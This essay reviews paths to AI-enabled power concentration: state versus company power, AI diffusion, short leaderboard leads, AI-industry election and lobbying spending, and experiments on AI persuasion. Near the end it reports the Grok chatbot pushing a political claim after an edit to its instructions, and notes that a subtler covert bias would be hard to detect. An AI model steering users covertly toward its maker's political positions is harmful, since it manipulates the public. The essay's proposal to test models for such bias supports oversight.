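*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post of 26 November for the newsletter of the research group Forethought, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future, if AI far more capable than people arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. If there is only an even chance that both conditions hold, the probability from these cases falls to about 12 per cent.

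Most of the 23 per cent involves a head of government. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes led by a company head alone add up to about 8 per cent, roughly a third of the total. The author puts this figure lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government, which can see the company growing too powerful and can stop it.

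These numbers combine one person's judgements with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates. The model may help make the judgements consistent, but it adds no evidence, and the author gives wide ranges. The figures also do not independently support the claim that states will prevail, because the author assumed something close to it when setting the odds for companies. A reader who thinks, with Cotra, that a company could get far ahead before its government noticed has reason to raise the 8 per cent. Treating the question as a simple contest between state and company gives too little attention to an alliance between a president and a company, in which each could remove the obstacle that normally stops the other.

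### A state can also be too weak

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, argues that fear of a too-powerful government can lead people to deny it powers it needs. The paper builds on the "narrow corridor" of the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society strong enough to control the state. They call a state controlled by society a Shackled Leviathan, one that dominates society a Despotic Leviathan, and one that can barely govern an Absent Leviathan.

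Bullock, Hammond and Krier think that artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could push a country out of the corridor on either side. It could give officials so much power to watch people that society can no longer restrain them. It could also spread so quickly to companies, criminals and other private groups that the government loses its authority and its ability to govern. People in an Absent Leviathan may be in danger from whoever has replaced the police.

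*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models to score the power of state and society in several countries over time. China after 1949 and Iran after 1979 leave the corridor for despotism, while Britain and the United States end inside it. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, the standard example of an absent state, ends with scores of only about 3.2 for both state and society. Because the scores come from AI models, they illustrate the theory better than they test it. Still, the Congolese case suggests that a weak state does not guarantee a strong society.

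A government that couldn't test frontier models, hire people who understand them or protect them from theft would struggle to stop either a criminal or an ambitious company. Leicht therefore wants the state to have real power over dangerous AI, but wants that power divided between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations. In the United States, the division between agencies might do little to restrain a president in a crisis, because the president appoints the heads of both kinds of agency. Congress and outside inspectors would be harder for a president to command, but they could check presidential power only if they had a legal right to see what the models were doing and enough expertise to understand it.

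## Whether a commercial lead lasts and spreads through the economy

People who fear that AI could make a company or a state too powerful assume that a lead in AI can grow large enough to matter outside the market. Sceptics doubt this because they expect rivals to match any advance within months and everyone else to take years to put it to use.

### Inventing a technology and putting it to use

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can keep under control and that its largest effects on the economy will take decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They offer this as the median outcome and admit that they can't be certain of it.

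*AI as Normal Technology* separates four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build products with it, such as an editor that helps programmers. Firms then decide whether to buy the products, and only later do they reorganise their work around them. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a laboratory breakthrough does little to speed up the last one. Narayanan's slides on the paper compare AI with the electrification of factories. Owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

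Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about countries in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions spread general-purpose technologies across their whole economies, but did not necessarily monopolise the newest inventions. Their schools and universities helped by training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States overtook it as an industrial power, which Ding attributes largely to the spread of machine tools through American industry.

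Ding held to this view in an early 2026 interview with the South China Morning Post, reprinted in *China vs. USA* (2026), where he predicted that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the contest between the two countries. He told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading technology. Others, including Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, see China as the country that has made diffusion its priority (quoted in Culbreth, *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion*, 2026). Microsoft estimated in November 2025 that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, against 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* converts these shares into about 58 million American users and 150 million Chinese ones, so the United States leads in the share of people using AI and China leads in the number.

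If Ding is right, a company's lead of a few months does little by itself to make its home country more powerful. But his theory is about nations over decades, and it doesn't cover what the company gains in the meantime. A country that put one company's model into all its hospitals and ministries would be following Ding's advice, but it would also be making itself dependent on that company.

### The sceptics' replies to the events of 2026

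In a May 2026 essay, the journalist Derek Thompson accepted that AI was affecting jobs slowly but argued that its cyber and biological risks were not normal. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that they had never relied on slow diffusion to limit misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They argued that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They would strengthen defences across society before restricting what companies may release, partly because they think hostile states can match the best models within months.

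A lead in office software may take years to become economic power because customers have to change how they work, but a company or an intelligence agency could use a lead in breaking into computer networks on the day it appears. The argument that slow adoption delays the benefits of a lead therefore applies to some of the routes from commercial success to power, but hardly at all to cyber power.

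The sceptics also had to answer Anthropic's September figures on how much of its research Claude leads. In a short note, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI falls far short of automating a whole process, and even further short of speeding up progress. A year earlier, he wrote, many people had expected software output to explode once AI wrote nearly all the code. Many teams have since reached that point, by his account, but they ship software only moderately faster and still need engineers. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, and people to keep doing the work between tasks.

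The evidence on research speed is mixed. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR had seen unpublished data from the company, so it had better access than Narayanan did. But Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback from AI to AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

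Narayanan has become more cautious about predicting that AI will spread slowly through the economy. He once told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that he didn't expect even self-improving AI to be an exception. In his July 2026 keynote at a machine learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and gave self-improvement as an example. He still thinks that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

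### Seven weeks at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the 17 models that led from then until June 2026 stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, Epoch AI found. The longest of these later leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. A company that is ahead for seven weeks has little time to turn its advantage into anything else.

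However, Epoch tracks which model leads, while the power that comes from a lead goes to the company. When o1 took the lead in December 2024, it replaced another OpenAI model that had led for 96 days, so the company was ahead for more than six months. By Epoch's scores, OpenAI also led from June to mid-November 2025, through three successive models, and again from December 2025 until at least June 2026, after Google had led for about three weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had changed hands 17 times. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, counts only 12 changes between companies, over a longer period.

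Many of these leads are also too small to mean much. Epoch counts any higher score as a change at the top, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had taken first place with a score of 161, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later table from Epoch, which sometimes recalculates its scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points, a difference that a customer would probably not have noticed.

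This closeness supports the sceptics better than the turnover does. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, DeLong reports that the top model's lead over the pack has fallen from 26 to 6 per cent, and infers that the market is no longer winner-take-all. His inference is reasonable, but the percentages are shaky because the index has no natural zero. Epoch sets the scale by assigning two models scores of 130 and 150, so a percentage difference between scores is as arbitrary as one between temperatures in Celsius.

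### Four months behind

Open-weight models also limit a company's lead, since customers can switch to one and stop paying. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged behind the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model released so far and calculated the time since the most recent date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. For example, if the best open-weight model on 1 May was about as good as the leading model on 1 January, the lag on 1 May would be four months.

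The four-month estimate depends on the meaning of "significantly". Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and treated the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The first test is generous to open models, so four months is probably a low estimate. The average gap in capability was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The gap is not closing either, since an earlier Epoch study found an average lag of three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

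Epoch gives two further reasons why the true gap may be wider. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. And the leading companies don't always release their best models, whether for safety, for profit or to hide their progress from rivals.

Suppose that a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and that a rival finishes an equally good one in May and releases it at once. Anyone comparing released models would see a lead of one month, although the company was really four months ahead. In general,

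measured lead = actual lead − (leader's delay before release − rival's delay before release)

An index of released models measures the gap between two companies accurately if both wait equally long before release. If the leader waits longer, the index understates its lead. The leader has most reason to wait when a model is dangerous or gives its own researchers an advantage, and such models are also the most likely to bring power outside the market. The index is therefore a good guide to which other models a hospital could buy, but a poor guide to what a company could privately offer an intelligence agency.

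### Fast adoption, small effects

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 per cent in November 2025 to 22 per cent in July 2026, according to Census figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would use AI by early 2031. That is faster than electric motors spread, though a firm counts as a user even if it does very little with AI.

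Other figures are much higher. Big Technology reports that 55.9 per cent of the payments company Ramp's customers paid for AI in September 2026. The Census covers a great many small shops and tradesmen, while Ramp's customers are probably more used to new software. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, argues that adoption surveys also miss AI that reaches businesses through other companies' software. It adds that even a gradual start wouldn't prove that AI will keep behaving like past technologies.

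Wider use of AI has hardly changed firms' profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 37 per cent of firms reported that AI had any effect on their earnings, the same share as a year earlier, although the share of large firms using AI agents at scale had risen from 27 to 40 per cent. Big Technology reports that only 13 per cent of chief information officers in a Gartner survey saw significant or transformational value from AI, and Ramp's customers did not increase their spending on AI use in August or September. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect profits to lag, because firms buy the tools first and learn to reorganise around them later.

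The suppliers don't have to wait that long for their money. The number of customers paying Anthropic more than $100,000 a year rose from 1,500 in December 2025 to 11,900 in June 2026. An AI company can therefore become rich enough to fund election campaigns well before its customers gain much from what they spend. But that money doesn't give it power over those customers. A firm whose profits haven't changed since it started using a model could give the model up fairly easily, unlike a hospital that uses one to read all its scans.

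### Cheap models and scarce chips

The suppliers may not stay rich. In *Up the Stack*, a July 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling access to models is a bad business in the long run because the leading models are much alike and customers can switch easily. They use the *Bertrand paradox*, a standard result in economics in which competition between two firms selling the same thing can drive the price down to the cost of serving one more customer.

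Suppose two companies have equivalent models and each spends $1 on computing to do the same job. If one charges $1.50, the other can take its customers by charging $1.40, and they will undercut each other until the price is close to $1. That leaves almost nothing to pay for training. A company whose model is worth 30 cents more per job to customers can charge about $1.30, but only until its rival catches up, which may take weeks, based on Epoch's figures.

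Railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines all followed this pattern, according to Narayanan and Kapur. Telecom firms increased fibre network capacity 186,000-fold in seven years around the end of the 1990s. Prices crashed, investors lost roughly $2 trillion, and most of the benefit went to businesses that used the networks. The other two industries they studied were partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it expensive for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC became almost the only firm able to make the most advanced chips.

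In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra give reasons to expect concentration among model developers as well. Training a model is a fixed cost, so the developer with the most customers pays the least per customer (*economies of scale*). If training costs $2 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $20 from each, while a company with 10 million has to recover $200. Developers also have *economies of scope*, because they can sell one model to lawyers, programmers, hospitals and armies without paying for a separate training run each time. This gives a company a commercial reason to enter one domain after another, even if its directors have no interest in power.

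Together, the two arguments are less reassuring than the lead times that sceptics cite. If competition keeps prices near the cost of computing, companies can't recover what they spend on training, and some will have to leave the market. Companies with other sources of profit, such as Google, or with very patient investors would survive. Customers can choose among many similar models today partly because investors are funding them, and that funding may not last.

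Leads in computing change much more slowly than leads in models. A company can release a model that beats the leader's within weeks, but a large data centre takes a year or more to build and a chip factory takes several years. Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) describes the cloud as an oligopoly of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, protected by high capital costs and by systems that work poorly with one another. Amazon and Google have also invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. The United States has most of the world's AI computing capacity, so its lead over other countries is wider than any gap between American developers. A country's lead in computing is therefore likely to outlast any one company's lead in models.

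Capital is scarce too, and very few newcomers could raise the sums that AI infrastructure requires. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers* reports a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products would have to bring in $650 billion a year to give investors a 10 per cent return on a projected $5 trillion of infrastructure. OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion over eight to ten years when its annual revenue was around $20 billion.

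Open-weight models only partly solve the problem, because a hospital that downloads one still needs chips and probably a cloud provider to run it. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by Narechania and Sitaraman, therefore calls open-source development an imperfect substitute for other kinds of competition. *Contested Ground* (2025), from an economic consultancy, agrees that the inputs are more concentrated than the products built on them, but finds little sign of the feedback loop that entrenched search engines and social networks, in which more users generated more data, which improved the product. It also warns against assuming that a company buys its suppliers to shut out rivals, since the purchase may simply make the company more efficient.

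### Moving into neighbouring markets

Narayanan and Kapur expect AI companies to escape low prices by moving "up the stack", from models into the software that businesses build on them. Makers of business software have kept gross margins of 75 per cent or more for decades, largely because their customers find it hard to leave. The two sceptics therefore come close to agreeing with their usual opponents, since they think a few companies could lock in their customers and that the time to worry is before this happens. Fideres' *The A.I. boom is following a familiar script* describes how the lock-in would build up as a firm's workflows, staff skills and automated agents come to depend on one model.

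After SpaceX bought Cursor, an editor in which programmers can use models from several developers, OpenAI announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end the editor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the last day. SpaceX has its own AI business, so OpenAI had an ordinary reason not to help a competitor. But OpenAI also sells a programming tool, and withholding its models from a rival tool could help it use its advantage in AI models to win the market for programming tools.

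How much this hurts Cursor depends on what other models it can offer. Programmers who want to keep the editor can use Claude in it, as long as Anthropic keeps supplying Cursor. If OpenAI had been a year ahead of everyone else, as it was with GPT-4, the same decision might have put Cursor out of business. A company with a short lead can still use its models to hurt neighbouring businesses, but it can do much less damage.

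Nvidia's position is stronger because it sells most of the chips that everyone else trains on. In September 2026 it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, the website where developers publish and download open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. The Next Web reported that Nvidia promised to leave the site open, though Pettit would give such a promise little weight. If Nvidia broke the promise, it could favour models and software that run best on its chips, and developers would have trouble moving such a large library and its users elsewhere.

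So far most large customers are hedging. Messer (2026) reports in *Rent the model. Own the harness. Own the network* that the share of enterprises using models from three or more families has risen from 68 to 81 per cent. Among Ramp's customers in September, 43.8 per cent paid Anthropic, 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI and 55.9 per cent paid for any AI, so at least 28.5 per cent, or about half of those who paid for AI, must have paid both. A firm with two suppliers is harder to threaten, though its most important work may still run on only one of them.

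### Britain's telegraph cables

British companies built most of the world's undersea telegraph network, mainly to carry commercial messages and news. The historian Daniel Headrick, in *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), puts the British share at about two-thirds of all undersea cable in the early 1890s. Foreign engineers understood telegraphy but lacked the other things a network needed. British factories made most of the cable, and British firms owned most of the ships that could lay and repair it. The insulation was gutta-percha, a latex from South-East Asian trees, which merchants traded mainly through British-ruled Singapore. The empire also had islands in every ocean where cables could come ashore.

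The government turned this commercial lead into a strategic one by paying subsidies with conditions attached. Official messages got priority, and the state could censor traffic in wartime. When it did so in the Boer War, France and Germany began to invest more heavily in their own cables. British planners also wanted a route around the world that touched only British territory, which was coloured red on their maps. The dominant company, Eastern Telegraph, opposed a cable across the Pacific because it would compete with its existing lines, so the governments of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand built one themselves. Their cable completed the All-Red Line in 1902. In 1911 a British defence committee calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the United Kingdom.

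Germany was far easier to isolate. On 5 August 1914, the morning after Britain declared war, a British ship cut Germany's cables in the English Channel. After that, Germany had to send its overseas messages by radio or over other countries' lines. In January 1917 its foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico against the United States. It went over an American diplomatic line that ran through London, where British codebreakers read it. Its publication helped bring the United States into the war.

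Britain gained its advantage in telegraph cables while it was losing its industrial lead to the United States and Germany. Ding's theory may explain why Britain fell behind, but a country that is falling behind can still control a bottleneck that matters in a war, as Britain did with the cables. The modern counterpart of the cables is the supply of chips and data centres. An AI model is more like the skill of telegraphy, which rivals could learn, and a spy can copy a model much faster than anyone can lay a cable.

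The bottleneck lasted about half a century, and short-wave radio did more to end it than rival cables did. In the late 1920s radio could carry messages across oceans so cheaply that the cable companies had to merge with their radio competitor. By then the cables had already served Britain through the First World War. Nvidia and the cloud companies could lose their position in a similar way if someone learned to train the best models with far less computing power.

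## Whether AI companies turn money and reach into political influence

Even if one AI company's lead over another lasts only weeks, the companies and their owners already have enough money to matter in politics. They can pay for election campaigns, lobby officials, help write the rules and influence voters through their own products. Public records cover the spending fairly well but rarely show whether it changed a vote or a law.

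### Two networks of donors

Since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, American committees called *super PACs* have been able to raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Two super PAC networks used money from the AI industry in the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation in place of state laws, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Public First wants stricter rules, and an affiliated group, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

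It is harder to say how far the companies themselves were seeking influence. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, and OpenAI describes itself as independent of the network, though OpenAI's global policy chief reportedly helped conceive it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Anthropic gave company money, but on condition that nobody spent it on elections, as Sledge reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). The condition may matter less than it appears, because a gift that covers a group's other costs can free other donors' money for campaigning. Robeyns would object to the Brockmans' gift as much as to a company's, because she is concerned with private fortunes.

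The committees' advertisements seldom mention AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One advertisement praised Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's political movement. Another called Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, a "MAGA warrior". The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* also found that such groups usually avoid their donors' main issues. Voters who respond to these advertisements are not expressing an opinion about AI, but the winner may still feel obliged to donors with strong views on it.

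### A House seat in Manhattan

The networks fought hardest over New York's 12th district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan, where Alex Bores ran in the 23 June primary. As a state legislator, Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires AI developers to be more open about safety. Leading the Future's committee for Democratic races spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), a tracker built on federal filings. Groups that favour stricter rules spent more than $19 million supporting him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* attributes over $13 million of this to Public First's network, $3.3 million to a group funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million to a group whose backers include AI workers.

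These sums come to just over $27 million. A Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda, which Investor.bg carried in Bulgarian, put the total above $29 million but gave no breakdown. The difference may lie in Public First's share. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks in federal records, which implies about $13 million from Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives $15 million, which would bring the total to about $29 million.

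Bores lost to Micah Lasher by about 35 per cent to 39. His supporters outspent Leading the Future by more than two to one, so the result doesn't show that the industry's money beat him. Lasher also had endorsements from the sitting congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. The attacks may have helped Bores by making him nationally known. His chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10 per cent when the attacks began to 31 per cent on the day before the vote.

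The money spent for Bores had no clear effect either. Jobs and Democracy PAC, Public First's main committee in the race, reported a running total of $3.9 million on 10 June in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). Roughly $9 million more must have followed in the last two weeks, yet Bores did no better than the May polls had suggested. The winner, Lasher, wasn't an ally of the industry. He had co-sponsored the AI safety bill in the state legislature, and he said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either company.

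Leading the Future may still have gained influence. Mukunda argues that every American politician now knows the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes, and that fear can deter them from opposing it. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported a similar warning from Bores. The claim is plausible but very hard to test, because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too afraid to introduce. The precedent is also mixed. Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC, spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. But he won a Senate seat again in 2026, when he campaigned on voters' unease about data centres.

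### The November results

By NDTV Profit's count, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won, with two races still undecided. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own figures, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it often backed likely winners. Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* described two of the group's Senate candidates as front-runners when the group announced its support. If each of the 48 already had an 85 per cent chance of winning, about 41 would have won without any help. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

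The committees often lost when they did take risks. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a closely linked committee spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (NDTV Profit gives $4.1 million). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* lists two other Republicans who lost with the network's backing, though the Democrat Jared Moskowitz kept his seat with its support. These are only a few cases, from a year when Democrats did well almost everywhere.

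Winning candidates backed by Public First include Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote state AI laws. They benefited from public hostility to the industry as well as from AI money. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. After the campaign against Bores, OpenAI's employees objected too, and Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. His retreat is an example of the leverage employees have over executives. Stead and Hobbs fear that executives could escape it if loyal AI systems replaced their staff.

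A successful candidate may also disappoint the donors. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then came out in favour of state AI regulation. After the election, the network's spokesman pointed out that 41 senators can block a regulatory law, because it needs 60 votes in the Senate. The same rule makes it hard for Leading the Future to get the federal law it wants, which would override state AI laws.

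The two networks oppose each other on regulation, which gives voters some of the protection that Dahl expected from divided leaders. But both promote AI and get most of their money from the technology industry. They may not oppose each other over government contracts or subsidies for data centres, where their donors may want the same thing. Elon Musk, who has his own AI company but also many other interests, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. About half of that went to support Republicans in Texas, who lost almost all the statewide races.

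### Lobbying

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying, OpenAI $1.53 million and Nvidia $2.15 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record, though Nvidia's isn't strictly comparable because it reports under a different legal definition. Anthropic registered to lobby only in 2023, and Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) recorded at least $50,000 in spending for the third quarter of that year. Its quarterly spending has since grown about fortyfold, but older technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter of 2026, and Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Public First's network spent about six times as much on the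 Manhattan primary as Anthropic spent on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026.

Disclosure forms state how much a company spent, which offices it contacted and which bills it discussed. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that the forms don't show whether the company supported a particular provision or got what it wanted. For example, Anthropic listed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data-centre developers pay their own electricity costs. The listing doesn't show whether Anthropic wanted Congress to pass, change or drop the bill.

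Higher spending may even be a sign that a company is in trouble. One main subject of lobbying in 2026 was federal control over the release of new models, according to a Financial Times report summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). The government had just halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model. The industry also badly wanted Congress to bar the states from regulating AI, but Congress refused, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

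Research on older industries also casts doubt on whether spending buys results. In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington and found that a side's resources were only weakly related to its success. Wealthy organisations often had wealthy opponents, and the side defending existing policy usually had the advantage. If the same holds for AI, a company has a better chance of stopping a new rule than of obtaining a new privilege.

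### Whose preferences become policy

The best-known evidence that money brings political influence in the United States comes from Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each about a proposed change in federal policy. For each proposal, they estimated support among people at the middle and the 90th percentile of the income distribution, and recorded the positions of powerful interest groups. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

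Support from middle-income people for a policy change seemed to matter when considered alone. In a statistical model that also included the views of affluent people and interest groups, it had almost no effect, while the other two had substantial effects. The government adopted about 45 per cent of the policy changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only 18 per cent of those that one in five supported.

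Later researchers disputed the result. Omar Bashir argued in 2015 that the model could miss real middle-class influence, partly because the two income groups' opinions were highly correlated. The model also explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47 per cent. Gilens replied to such criticism that people have no influence of their own if they get what they want only when the rich also want it.

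These criticisms mostly concern the affluent, so they do less damage to the finding about interest groups, which is the more relevant one for AI companies. Gilens and Page measured the balance among groups as

ln(groups in favour + 1) − ln(groups against + 1)

and gave half weight to groups with only a mild preference. If five groups favour a policy and none opposes it, the balance is about 1.8. If five oppose it as well, the balance is zero. When AI companies disagree about regulation, their influence would partly cancel out, but when they agree it would add up. The model can't predict how much influence they have now, since the data end in 2002, before super PACs existed, and a correlation doesn't prove that lobbying caused the outcomes.

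### Access to the people who write the rules

Officials settle many details of regulation in advisory committees and consultations, which attract less attention than elections. Companies have an advantage in these settings because they know their own models best. Industry already supplies the largest group of AI witnesses in Congress. Mukunda describes executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind sitting with national leaders at the G7 summit in France as if they were equals. In September, six companies made a legally non-binding agreement with the White House to police themselves.

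Campaign donations can help people get meetings with senior policymakers. In an experiment published in 2016, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with an advocacy group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet local supporters. All the supporters had donated to campaigns, but the group mentioned this only to a random selection of the offices. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the other offices did. The experiment measured attendance, not whether the meetings changed anyone's vote.

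OpenAI asked European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as its GPT-3 as inherently high-risk, according to European Commission documents that Time magazine obtained and reported on in June 2023. The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat them that way. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for the same outcome, so it is unclear how much OpenAI influenced the result. The industry's influence on New York's RAISE Act is more ambiguous. The governor signed it despite industry opposition, but with reduced fines, as Janssen recounts in *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (2026).

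### Chatbots against champion debaters

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models persuade people better than human experts do. The researchers ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group talked to an AI model about something unrelated to politics. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human.

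| Human persuaders | Change they produced, in points | AI's additional effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to the control group. The debaters included four world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

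The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. It sent replies of 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. A company that wanted to mislead voters might therefore lose little persuasive power by making false claims.

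In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per participant compared with the control group, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If one voter in ten had such a conversation, the average change across the electorate would be about 1.3 points immediately and 0.2 points months later. Even these estimates assume that voters would respond like paid survey participants, and they measure agreement with a policy, not vote share. Repeated conversations might have a larger effect,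 but the experiments didn't test them.

### From ability to use

These experiments show that AI models can persuade people, but not that any company has used its chatbot to gain political influence for itself. Hackenburg and colleagues explain that a supplier could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them.

The closest known incident involved Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. In May 2025 it began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Whoever made the change, the incident showed that a single edit could put a political message in front of a large audience. The edit was so clumsy that users noticed at once, but a slight bias in answers about AI regulation would be much harder to find. Researchers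 could ask several companies' models about policies on which the companies disagree, and check whether each model favours its maker's position. They would need to repeat the test often, because a company can change its model at any time.

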